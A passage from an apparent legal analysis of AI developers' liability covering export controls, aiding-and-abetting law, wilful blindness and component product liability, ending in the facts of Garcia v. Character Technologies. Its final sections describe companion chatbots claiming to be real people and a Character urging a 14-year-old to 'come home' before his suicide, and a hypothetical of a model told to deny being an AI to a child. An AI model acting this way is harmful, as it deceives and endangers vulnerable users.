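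In November 2025, the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal. It said in *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025) that the minister had not claimed to apply the licensing criteria when he made the exemption. So the government had set the clear-risk test aside for the parts, and had not found that they passed it. In September 2026, F-35 parts were still largely exempt, and Britain had by then refused more than 50 further applications for exports to Israel (Eichner, 2026, *UK nearly triples blocked arms export licences to Israel as policy tightens*).

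The Dutch case concerned parts whose destination was known. According to Parket bij de Hoge Raad (2024), the office that advises the Dutch Supreme Court, American-owned parts are stored at a hub in Woensdrecht and delivered from there to Israel and other countries. A general licence from 2016 allowed these deliveries without a separate application for each one. After three NGOs sued, an appeal court in February 2024 found a clear risk of serious violations and ordered the deliveries to Israel to stop.

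The Dutch Supreme Court (2025) overturned that order on 3 October 2025. It held that a minister has no duty to reassess an existing licence when circumstances change. If the minister does reassess it, however, the clear-risk test is binding, and deliveries under the licence must stop if the minister finds a clear risk. The court also held that the appeal court should have sent the question back to the minister instead of judging the risk itself. The Supreme Court's own Procurator General had argued for a duty to reassess whenever relevant new information emerges (Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders, 2025, *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts*). Without such a duty, a government could avoid the binding test by never reopening a licence.

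The ban on deliveries to Israel stayed in force throughout. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), a November letter to parliament, kept it and promised another review within six months. The review did not cover parts the hub sends to other countries.

Both governments therefore stopped parts they could identify as going to Israel and kept supplying the rest of the programme. Neither court set a contribution test for parts nobody can trace. Britain's reason for the exemption was that stopping supply to one user would mean stopping it to all. That reason would also apply to a developer that has already published its model's weights, but it is normally a poor excuse for one that hosts its model, because that developer can close one customer's account and leave the others open.

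### Hosted access, weights and published files

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that, to comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports Anthropic's explanation that it had no technical way to block only foreign nationals at such short notice.

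The government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Two weeks later, the government let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and the following week it withdrew the controls on both models. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

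The June letter's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The letter treated access to a hosted model as an export anyway. It relied partly on a power to require a licence by notifying a company that foreign military-intelligence services might obtain an item. That power concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners everywhere.

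Mayer Brown notes that a bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit power over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the letter. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the Commerce Secretary's announcement that exporters of the two models no longer needed a licence. Under the older opinions, hosted access is generally not an export, but a developer can no longer assume that the government will follow those opinions.

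A rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule could affect a Chinese company that rents chips abroad to train its own model, but it does not create a general licence requirement for sending questions to someone else's model.

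Sending the weights themselves to a customer abroad looks much more like an ordinary export, because a file leaves the country. The AI Diffusion Rule created a specific control for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the government decided not to enforce it, so that control had no practical effect. The general rules remain in force, so a developer that put a model on a foreign army's closed network would have to check the catch-all rules, and also the Munitions List if it had fine-tuned the model for targeting.

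Published open weights face the fewest export controls, because software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction generally falls outside the EAR, including its catch-all rules. The Diffusion Rule would have kept this exemption. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

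A developer may need a licence to install one copy of a model for a foreign defence ministry, where it knows the customer, but not to publish the same weights, which any defence ministry could then download. The usual justification for this difference is that nobody can license each recipient of something already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control once they publish, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. One obvious chokepoint is just before publication, but requiring a licence then could conflict with the American right to free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system.

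## When does supplying a general tool count as aiding a wrongdoer?

Export rules apply before an item leaves the country. After someone has been hurt, a victim or prosecutor can argue that the supplier is also liable for helping the wrongdoer. American lawyers call this aiding and abetting, which requires a wrong by someone else, assistance from the supplier, and a guilty state of mind.

Deciding whether the developer of a general-purpose model aided a wrongdoer is difficult mainly because it depends on the developer's state of mind. Suppose a fraudster uses the model to write letters that cheat pensioners out of their savings. The developer is negligent if it should have noticed the fraud but didn't. It is reckless if it saw a substantial and unjustified risk of fraud and carried on. It acts knowingly if it knew what this customer was doing, and purposely if it meant its help to make the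 fraud succeed. Negligence is rarely enough for aiding, and courts disagree about how much more to require.

### The burglar's bookkeeper

The leading American civil case on aiding a wrongdoer is *Halberstam v. Welch*. Linda Hamilton was in a relationship with Bernard Welch, a burglar who stole antiques and jewellery. According to Whittemore, she kept track of the goods stored in their basement, did secretarial work and accepted cheques from his buyers. By 1978 the couple's combined income was more than $1 million a year. In 1980 Welch killed Michael Halberstam during a burglary. Hamilton was not there, and Tomaszewski notes that nobody alleged she even knew of the killing.

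The D.C. Circuit held her liable for the death in 1983. It required that she was generally aware of her role in an illegal activity, and that she knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. To decide whether help is substantial, courts weigh six factors, which the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, lists in its summary of a later case:

- the nature of the act assisted
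- the amount of assistance
- whether the defendant was present
- the defendant's relation to the wrongdoer
- the defendant's state of mind
- how long the assistance lasted

Hamilton's tasks would have been innocent if she had done them for an honest antiques dealer. A developer therefore cannot escape liability just by showing that its model did ordinary clerical work. But Hamilton had one client and could see the stolen goods in her basement, whereas most developers have millions of customers and know very little about any of them.

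### Twitter and ISIS

In 2016 Congress allowed Americans injured by international terrorism to sue anyone who had aided the attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance", and named *Halberstam* as the framework for such claims. In 2017 a gunman acting for the Islamic State group (ISIS) killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS supporters were using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little to remove them.

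In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim by relatives of an ISIS attack victim that social media companies had aided and abetted the attack. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the Court read "aids and abets" to mean "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The relatives had to connect the companies to the attack itself, and general support for ISIS was not enough. The companies' failure to remove ISIS supporters from their platforms was mostly inaction.

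The relatives also argued that the platforms' algorithms had recommended ISIS videos to likely sympathisers. The Court replied that the same algorithms sorted everyone's content, so matching some ISIS videos with some users did not turn passive help into active help. A developer could say the same of a model that answers terrorists as it answers everyone else. The comparison is imperfect, because the platforms' algorithms recommended videos that other people had made. A language model might write the plan for an attack, and the Court did not consider that kind of help.

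The opinion also did not settle how much a supplier must know. In *Reading Minds*, Mentzer (2025) finds three tests in the opinion, based on knowledge, purpose and an intent to facilitate the wrong. He proposes a sliding scale, on which weaker evidence of the defendant's state of mind would require stronger evidence of its assistance, and vice versa. On that scale, a developer that knew a lot about one violent customer might be liable for fairly modest help.

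Other suppliers may also know their customers better than Twitter did. The Transnational Litigation Blog gives the example of banks, which a court might reasonably treat more strictly for this reason. A developer that reads a customer's system prompt may know more about that customer's business than Twitter did about a typical user. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in a separate opinion that cases with different facts could have different results.

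### Gun makers and a mail-order pharmacy

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers in 2021, arguing that they had aided illegal sales by U.S. dealers to people who supplied Mexican drug cartels. It accused the manufacturers of supplying dealers they knew were breaking the law, failing to control their distribution networks, and designing guns that appealed to cartel members, such as a Colt pistol with a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

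In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico. A federal statute shields gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. Mexico could avoid this protection only by showing that the makers had knowingly broken a gun law, which can include aiding someone else's offence. The Court therefore applied the ordinary federal criminal law of aiding, which requires a person to take an active step to further a crime and to intend to facilitate it.

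Justice Elena Kagan drew three principles from earlier cases. First, aiding usually concerns specific wrongful acts. A supplier can be liable for a whole category of crimes, but only if its participation is correspondingly "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Second, failing to act rarely counts as aiding unless the supplier had an independent duty to act. Third, ordinary business that occasionally helps a criminal is unlikely to count as aiding, even if the supplier knows some customers will misuse the goods.

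She contrasted this ordinary merchant with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the Court upheld in 1943. Direct Sales supplied morphine to Dr John Tate, a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which is at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even after federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

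Liability depended on how the pharmacy treated Tate, even though morphine was a lawful medicine and most of the pharmacy's customers may have been honest. A developer would be in a similar position if its sales staff offered a volume discount to a call centre after the police warned them that the centre was defrauding pensioners.

Mexico made no such allegation. It said the manufacturers sold to honest and dishonest dealers on the same terms. They also sold to independent distributors, who resold to the dealers, and Mexico gave no good reason to think the manufacturers knew which dealers were breaking the law. A developer that sells through a cloud company could make the same argument, but the argument would be less convincing if the developer's own investigators had traced a fraud to a particular account.

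Even knowingly supplying a lawbreaker may not count as aiding. The Supreme Court called it "far from clear" that selling to known rogue dealers could ever be enough on its own. It left the question open because Mexico had not plausibly alleged such sales.

Under the ruling, an AI developer does not become an accomplice just by knowing in general that some customers commit crimes, or by failing to police independent integrators. Selling a feature that criminals like does not count as aiding them if many lawful customers want it too. But the ruling does not extend gun makers' statutory immunity to AI developers, so victims can still sue them for negligence or for supplying a defective product. Legislators could also create a duty to monitor particular uses, which would weaken a developer's argument that it had merely failed to act.

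Victims can also bring aiding claims under state law. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let one proceed against Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which was mainly a product liability case about a companion app.

### 163,000 notices

Cox Communications, an internet provider, had far more specific warnings than the gun makers did. In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent it more than 163,000 notices identifying accounts that allegedly shared music illegally. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) describes Cox's response, a 13-strike policy that began with polite requests. Cox closed 32 accounts for repeated infringement during those two years, and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills.

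A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. In March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the finding of liability. Seven justices held that a service provider is liable for contributing to its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, for example by advertising its service as a way to get free music, or that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial lawful use. Continuing to serve a customer the provider knows is infringing is not enough to make it liable.

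A general-purpose model has substantial lawful uses, but its developer could still be liable for inducement if it advertised the model as a way to get the text of new novels without buying them. In an earlier case about file-sharing software, the Court treated the lack of filters as supporting evidence of intent, though weak safeguards would not prove inducement on their own. Cox's warnings and suspensions counted in its favour, so a usage policy could help a developer in court even if the developer rarely closes accounts.

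The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) says the Supreme Court's ruling on internet service providers also makes it harder to sue AI companies over copyright infringement by their users. The ruling does not decide whether a developer itself infringes copyright by copying books to train a model, or because the model reproduces them.

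The Court also left intact a separate rule that a company that profits directly from infringement can be liable if it could have supervised or stopped the infringer. Cox had escaped liability under that rule because its customers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. Many developers instead charge for each unit of text the model processes, so a copyright owner could argue that they earn more whenever a customer infringes more.

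Trademark law may also remain stricter. Under a 1982 decision that *Cox* did not mention, a supplier is liable if it continues to supply someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. A developer that learned a customer was using its model to design fake brand labels might have to stop serving that customer, but might not have to if the customer was copying novels. Ochoa expects trademark defendants to use *Cox* to challenge the 1982 decision.

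Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept ordinary aiding liability available in copyright cases. In her view, a court can sometimes infer intent when a supplier goes ahead despite being substantially certain that the wrong will follow. Cox lacked that certainty because, even after three notices about a family home, it would not know who in the household was infringing, or whether a neighbour was using the Wi-Fi. A developer that hosts its model can have much better evidence of what an integrator is doing, such as a system prompt that instructs the model to reproduce a particular publisher's novels.

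### What Cisco allegedly built

The next ruling involved a company that, unlike an indifferent merchant, had allegedly promoted its product for the wrongful use. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese authorities banned in 1999, sued the American technology company Cisco Systems in 2011. They alleged that Cisco had designed and built much of the Golden Shield, a system for identifying and tracking the movement's members online. Cisco's Chinese marketing materials allegedly promised to tailor the technology to the campaign against Falun Gong, and its engineers in California allegedly helped upgrade the system for years. According to the complaint, officials used the information to find members and force them to renounce their beliefs under torture.

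No court tested these allegations at trial. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (June 2026), the Supreme Court ended the case because of the statutes the victims had sued under. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners over violations of international law. The justices held, six to three, that courts may not create new rights to sue under it, which leaves at most three wrongs familiar in the 18th century, such as piracy. The majority reasoned that because the victims had no right to sue over the torture, they had no right to sue someone for aiding it.

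One of the plaintiffs, a US citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows suits against a person who "subjects" someone to torture. The Court held that aiding torture does not count as subjecting someone to it. Jackson and Kagan agreed with that result but objected to any suggestion that a statute must use particular words to cover aiding.

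*Cisco* bars two ways to sue a developer in American courts, even for victims who say the developer custom-built a tool of persecution. The ruling does not decide whether the alleged work would amount to aiding torture. The company itself did not dispute before the Supreme Court that international law prohibits aiding such crimes. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about whether knowledge was enough or the supplier needed purpose, and the ruling did not settle this because it no longer mattered under the statute.

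Americans injured by terrorism can still sue those who aided it under the law applied in *Taamneh*, because Congress expressly included aiding in that law. Prosecutors can charge a company with aiding a federal crime, and victims may have claims under state law or in other countries. Congress could also create a new right to sue.

### Knowledge or purpose in international criminal law

International criminal law covers genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. It matters to developers because many of the military and surveillance uses described earlier would involve such crimes if they went badly wrong. International tribunals have prosecuted individuals, not companies, so the defendant would be an executive or an engineer.

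Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, covers a person who aids a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, including by providing the means to commit it. On a strict reading, an executive who sells a model to a brutal security service only for the money does not have that purpose, even if he knows how the service will use it.

Article 25(3)(d) gives prosecutors a way around this. It covers a person who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, knowing that the group intends to commit it. In 2014 the court convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, on this basis, partly for arranging the supply of weapons used in an attack on a village. An executive who knew that a security service planned to torture detainees might be liable under the same provision, whatever his own motive.

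The United Nations tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda used a knowledge standard. Someone who gave practical help was guilty if he knew it would assist the crime and it had a substantial effect on the crime, even if he did not share the criminal's aims. The prosecution did not have to show that the crime would have been impossible without him, so under this standard a developer could not avoid liability by pointing out that the customer could have used a competitor's model.

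In February 2013 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslav tribunal appeared to add another requirement, that the accused "specifically directed" the aid towards the crimes. Momčilo Perišić had been chief of staff of the Yugoslav army, which supplied weapons, fuel and officers to Bosnian Serb forces that besieged Sarajevo and murdered thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica. The trial judges had sentenced him to 27 years. The appeal judges acquitted him because the prosecution had not proved that he directed the aid in this way. The Bosnian Serb army was also fighting an ordinary war, and the supplies could have been meant for that.

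Another court soon rejected this reasoning. Charles Taylor, a former president of Liberia, had sent arms and ammunition to rebels in Sierra Leone who killed, raped and mutilated civilians. In September 2013, the appeals chamber of the Special Court for Sierra Leone upheld his conviction and his 50-year sentence, holding that specific direction was not required. In January 2014, the Yugoslav tribunal's appeals chamber agreed in the case of Nikola Šainović, a former deputy prime minister of Yugoslavia, and rejected the reasoning it had used to acquit Perišić.

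The disagreement matters for general-purpose tools because customers who use them for crimes usually use them for lawful work too. Suppose an army uses one model both to plan fuel deliveries and to choose villages to burn, and the developer knows about both uses. Under *Perišić*, the developer's staff could argue in their defence that they had supported the army in general. Under *Taylor* and *Šainović*, that defence would fail if the model had a substantial effect on the burnings. Supporters of the stricter rule worried that without it, officials of any government that arms an imperfect ally could face prosecution. The tribunals answered that the requirements of knowledge and substantial effect already protect people whose help is innocent or trivial.

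### Two men who sold chemicals

Suppliers of ordinary commercial products have been imprisoned or hanged for what their customers did. Bruno Tesch owned a German firm that sold Zyklon B, a poison gas for killing lice and other pests. The SS used it to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and a technician, Joachim Drosihn. The defendants said they had believed the gas was for disinfection, and the camps did use some of it for that purpose.

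The prosecution had to prove that prisoners had died from the gas, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew its purpose. The court sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death. There was little direct evidence of what Weinbacher knew, but he ran the firm during Tesch's frequent travels. The court acquitted Drosihn after its legal adviser had asked whether he was in a position to influence or prevent the deliveries. A distinction based on that kind of influence might also protect a junior engineer at an AI developer more than the executive who approves its contracts.

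Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol during the 1980s. The chemical is used in the textile industry but also to make mustard gas, which Saddam Hussein's forces used against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians. A Dutch court convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes in 2005. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because it had no proof that he knew Iraq's leaders intended to destroy the Kurds as a group. His final sentence was 16 and a half years.

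In both cases, the product had civilian uses, and the seller could be convicted without wanting anyone to die. But each man sold large amounts of one substance to a customer he knew. Neither case supports convicting someone who sells a general product to the public and suspects that one of the buyers may be a murderer.

Newer cases concern companies that made payments or asked for protection. The French cement company Lafarge kept a plant open in Syria during the civil war, and its subsidiary paid ISIS and other armed groups to let it operate. In 2021 France's highest court for criminal cases held that an accomplice to crimes against humanity need only know that others are committing or about to commit them, and help them do so. Lafarge pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 to conspiring to support terrorist groups and agreed to pay $778 million. A trial that opened in Paris in November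 2025 dealt with terrorism financing and sanctions breaches. It could not settle whether Lafarge was an accomplice to crimes against humanity, because that was under separate investigation.

Swedish prosecutors charged two executives of the former Lundin Oil with complicity in war crimes in Sudan between 1999 and 2003. They alleged that the company had asked the government to secure its oil operations, knowing that the army and allied militias would do so by attacking civilians. Both men denied the charges, and their trial opened in Stockholm in September 2023. Unlike a developer that leaves an account open, the executives allegedly asked for the military operations that led to the crimes.

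### From open sale to custom work

The table below compares these standards through a hypothetical case in which a security agency uses a hosted model to find members of a banned church, whom its officers then torture. At first the agency is an anonymous customer. The developer later learns that some governments misuse its model in this way, but not which ones. Then a human rights group sends the developer convincing evidence that this agency's account is being used this way. Finally, the developer's engineers adapt the model to recognise church members from their messages. The American column assumes that some statute or state law allows an aiding claim.

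| What the developer knows or does | American aiding law | Tribunals' knowledge standard | Rome Statute purpose standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells access to anyone, with no sign of this use | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Knows that some customers persecute people | Not liable without much more | Probably not liable | Not liable |
| Learns what this agency does and continues to serve it | Unsettled | Probably liable if the help is substantial | Probably not liable without further evidence of purpose |
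| Adapts the model to find church members | Strong case for liability | Liable if it knows about the torture and the help is substantial | A court could infer purpose from the work |

Most of the disagreement is about the third row. The developer could describe its conduct there as failing to close an account, and cite *Taamneh* and *Cox*. But each time the agency uploads a list of messages, the developer's computers produce a new list of suspects. That looks more like repeated help than a failure to act, especially if the developer also gives the agency technical support. No American ruling discussed here settles which description is right for a hosted model.

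The evidence must also show that the supplier had the guilty state of mind when it gave the help. A developer that published its model's weights last year and hears about the agency today cannot have intended last year to help with the torture, and it cannot take the files back. It could still become an accomplice if it helps the agency install the model after the warning. The developer of a hosted model does not have this excuse for any use after the warning, because the model runs on its own computers.

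Custom work changes the case because it gives the developer a part in the particular wrong, but only if the adaptation is related to that wrong. Translating the menus into the agency's language would be weak evidence of purpose. If the engineers measured their success by how many church members the model found, the work would be hard to explain without such a purpose. They might still say that they had expected the agency to monitor people, not torture them, and what they had read about the agency would then matter a great deal.

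When an integrator stands between the developer and the agency, it is harder to prove what the developer knew. The developer may have adapted the model for a software firm that called its product a tool for "community safety". Anyone accusing the developer would need evidence that it knew who the final customer was, or that it had avoided finding out.

### Choosing not to know

Courts do not let a supplier escape a knowledge requirement by deliberately avoiding the facts. American courts call such avoidance wilful blindness. Ochoa sets out the test from *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 Supreme Court patent case. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly likely to be true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

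The defendant in that case, Pentalpha, had copied a rival's deep fryer. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it had copied the design. The Court treated this wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. Recklessness or negligence would not have been enough.

Suppose a developer's safety team reports that an account is probably being used to defraud pensioners, and asks to read its stored requests. A manager refuses because "then we'd have to do something about it". He believes the fraud is likely and has taken a step to avoid confirming it, so he meets both parts of the test for wilful blindness. A developer that never built a monitoring system may be negligent, but it is probably not wilfully blind to any particular fraud.

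Zero data retention falls between these examples. As under the export rules, much depends on why the developer agreed to it. But the Supreme Court's test is somewhat harder to meet than the export rules, because it requires a deliberate step to avoid learning more, and disregarding known facts is not enough by itself.

Proof of wilful blindness can substitute only for proof of knowledge. In a copyright case after *Cox*, even actual knowledge does not prove intent, so proving wilful blindness would not help the copyright owner much. The same is true wherever the law requires purpose. A developer therefore gains most from not looking for misuse when knowledge would be enough to make it liable but general suspicion would not.

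### Critics and defenders of the American rulings

Ochoa's main criticism of *Cox* is that the majority treated a service like a product. A company that sold video recorders in the 1980s knew that some buyers would copy films illegally, but it couldn't tell which ones and had no further dealings with them. An internet provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can end it. This objection is even stronger for hosted models, because the developer can refuse a single request or close one account and, unlike an internet provider, produces the output itself.

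Congress had offered internet providers protection from copyright claims if, among other things, they adopted a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Sotomayor also argued that providers have little reason to earn that protection after *Cox*, because they no longer face any realistic risk of liability. AI developers could draw the same conclusion about copyright, although many have other reasons to police their models, including the risk of losing customers.

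Critics also accuse the Court of overriding Congress. The Transnational Litigation Blog argues that Congress told judges in 2016 to follow *Halberstam*, but the Court imposed its own narrower rule. The blog contrasts this with a 2010 ruling on the separate crime of giving material support to terrorists, in which the Court counted even help meant for peaceful activities as support, because such help frees resources for violence. In *Cisco*, the three dissenters objected that the majority had in effect overruled a 2004 precedent without admitting it. They also pointed out that the United States had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong for years, so a suit against an American company was unlikely to do much harm to relations with China.

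The majority answered that only Congress should create suits of this kind, because they require American judges to decide whether a foreign government has committed terrible crimes. That argument does not depend on how Cisco behaved. The alleged victims had spent 15 years in court by the time they lost.

The defence of *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* is stronger because it rests on how a broader rule would affect everyone else. If general knowledge of misuse were enough, phone companies and email providers could be liable for nearly every crime planned on their services. An AI developer facing that risk might refuse to serve anyone who asked about weapons, including historians and museum curators. Mentzer wants terrorism victims to have a real remedy but also wants to protect ordinary business.

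Some scholars defend the result in *Cox* but dislike its reasoning. Ochoa himself thinks losing internet access is too severe a penalty for alleged copyright infringement, since a whole household may depend on the connection. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) write that the majority misdescribed earlier cases and mangled the ordinary meaning of "intent", but warn critics not to "miss the forest".

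The argument about households is weaker for a business that has built a fraud tool on a hosted model. Closing its account would affect the business's other customers but would not cut off a family's access to banking and schoolwork. Courts could hold that a developer is aiding such a business if it continues to serve it once it has reliable evidence of a specific, continuing crime. They could still protect developers that know only that some misuse occurs. Courts would have to decide how good the evidence must be, because a competitor or a hostile government could make false accusations to get an honest firm shut out. The rule would also favour developers that had never investigated their customers over those that had, unless their ignorance was deliberate enough to count as wilful blindness.

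## When is the maker of a component liable for the finished product?

Someone who sues a supplier for aiding a wrong has to prove what the supplier knew or intended. Under strict product liability, an injured person has to show only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. This suits many people hurt by AI products, because when a companion app or a medical chatbot harms a user, usually no one intended the harm.

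Most products contain parts from several companies. If a car's brakes fail, the driver can sue the car maker, and she may also want to sue the company that made the brake hose. American and European law both have special rules for component makers. The developer of a model inside someone else's app is in much the same position as a component maker.

### The American rule for components

Most American product liability law is state law, made largely by judges. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises that law in books called Restatements, which have no legal force until a court adopts them. Section 5 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* covers liability for components. In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (Drowota, 2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 and found that every court to face the question had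 accepted the same basic rule.

Under section 5, the seller of a component is liable in either of two situations:

- The component is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
- The seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the design of the product, the integration makes the product defective, and the product's defect causes the harm.

A brake hose that cracks because its rubber is too weak is defective in itself, so the hose maker is liable along with the car maker. In an earlier Tennessee case, the furnace itself was not defective, but a worker's employer had installed it with an open pit around it, and the worker fell in. The furnace maker had known about the installation plans, and a jury found against it. The judge overturned the verdict because the furnace heated and stored metal as it should, and the employer had created the pit.

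*Davis* shows where substantial participation might begin. McArthur Davis, a 25-year-old labourer, worked on a line of metal presses at a microwave oven factory in Memphis. Komatsu had made the presses and fitted each with a "light curtain", an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything crossed it. But the layout put a robot in the path of the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that curtain turned off. A colleague restarted the line while Davis was reaching in to remove scrap, and Davis lost three fingers and half his thumb.

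Komatsu's technician had installed the presses, but another supplier, Orii, had drawn the layout to the factory's specifications and supplied the master control panel. A federal trial judge rejected the claims against Komatsu. Davis settled with Orii, so no court decided whether Orii had substantially participated. Drawing the layout of the whole line is much closer to substantial participation than supplying a press that works properly.

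Under the official comments on section 5, a supplier also participates substantially if it designs a component to perform specifically as part of the buyer's product, helps change the product so that it can accept the component, or plays a large role in choosing the component. Building a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice about it is not enough on its own. On this view, a developer would not become liable just because its help desk explained how to connect an app to the model. It might become liable if its engineers wrote the app's system prompt, chose its safety filters or fine-tuned a version of the model for that app alone.

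Courts usually justify the rule by arguing that a supplier liable for every customer's product would need experts in every customer's trade. Those experts would then second-guess a company that is already responsible for the finished product. Drowota quotes a federal court which concluded that higher costs and stifled innovation outweighed the benefit of giving injured people "an additional pocket" to claim from.

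This reasoning fits a developer that publishes open weights, since it may not know that an app exists. It is less convincing when the developer hosts the model, because software can check thousands of system prompts far more easily than a press maker could inspect its customers' factories. Still, learning from a prompt that an app recommends children's medicines does not make the developer an expert in children's medicine.

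### When the buyer should already know

A supplier can also be sued for failing to warn people about a danger. It may have a defence if it sold to a knowledgeable buyer, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Webb v. Special Electric* in 2016. William Webb developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after handling pipes made by Johns-Manville. Special Electric had supplied some of the asbestos.

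The court held that a supplier may sometimes leave it to the buyer to warn the people who will be exposed to the danger. The supplier must either have warned the buyer adequately or have known that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger. It must also have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn them. Whether this reliance is reasonable depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to warn people, and how practical it would be for the supplier to warn them directly.

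Special Electric still lost. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos in general, but the evidence did not establish that it knew how dangerous this particular type was, or that Special Electric had relied on it to warn anyone.

Developers have good reason to want this defence, because the integrator controls what an app's users see. A hospital group with its own AI testing team could be a knowledgeable buyer. A two-person start-up that signed up with a credit card probably isn't one, so the developer would have to warn it. A contract term saying that outputs may be inaccurate would hardly warn the start-up that the model tends to misread decimal points on medicine labels. Even a good warning answers only the claim that the developer failed to warn, so the developer could still be liable for a model it could reasonably have made safer.

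### Is an obedient model defective?

The Restatement recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a corrupted copy of a model's weights would. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm, and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. A product can also be defective because its instructions or warnings are inadequate.

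Most arguments about general-purpose models would concern design. When a model complies with a harmful request, its developer can compare the model to a kitchen knife, which is not defective just because it can cut people. A model also needs to follow instructions to be useful. But a developer can train a model to refuse some requests and still answer others, and a knife maker has no similar way to limit what a blade cuts.

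The design test therefore depends on how much less useful a safer version would be to lawful users. Suppose training could prevent 95 percent of the cases in which a model encourages suicidal users, but would make it wrongly refuse one in 10,000 ordinary requests. Leaving out that training would look like a design defect. If the only safer version also refused to discuss grief, depression or much of literature, the developer would have a much better defence.

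Liability also depends on whether the integrator instructed the model to do the harmful thing. An integrator that tells a companion app's model to deny being an AI, even to a child who sincerely asks, has designed a dangerous app. The developer could argue that its model only followed the integrator's instruction, but the child's parents could reply that the developer should have trained the model to ignore that instruction in every product. If the model invents a wrong dose in answer to a sensible question, the developer can't blame the instruction.

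### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known American test of these ideas is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Judge Anne Conway had to decide whether a mother could sue Google over a companion app that Google did not run. Conway took the following facts from the mother's complaint, as a judge must at that stage.

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character A.I. in April 2023. The app, which was rated for children aged 12 and over, let people talk to invented "Characters", many of which insisted they were real people. Sewell mostly talked to Characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were sexual, and he wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the Characters. He withdrew from his family and quit the basketball team. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder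 without knowing about the app. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and exchanged messages with the Character, which asked him to come home to it as soon as possible. He died by suicide moments later.

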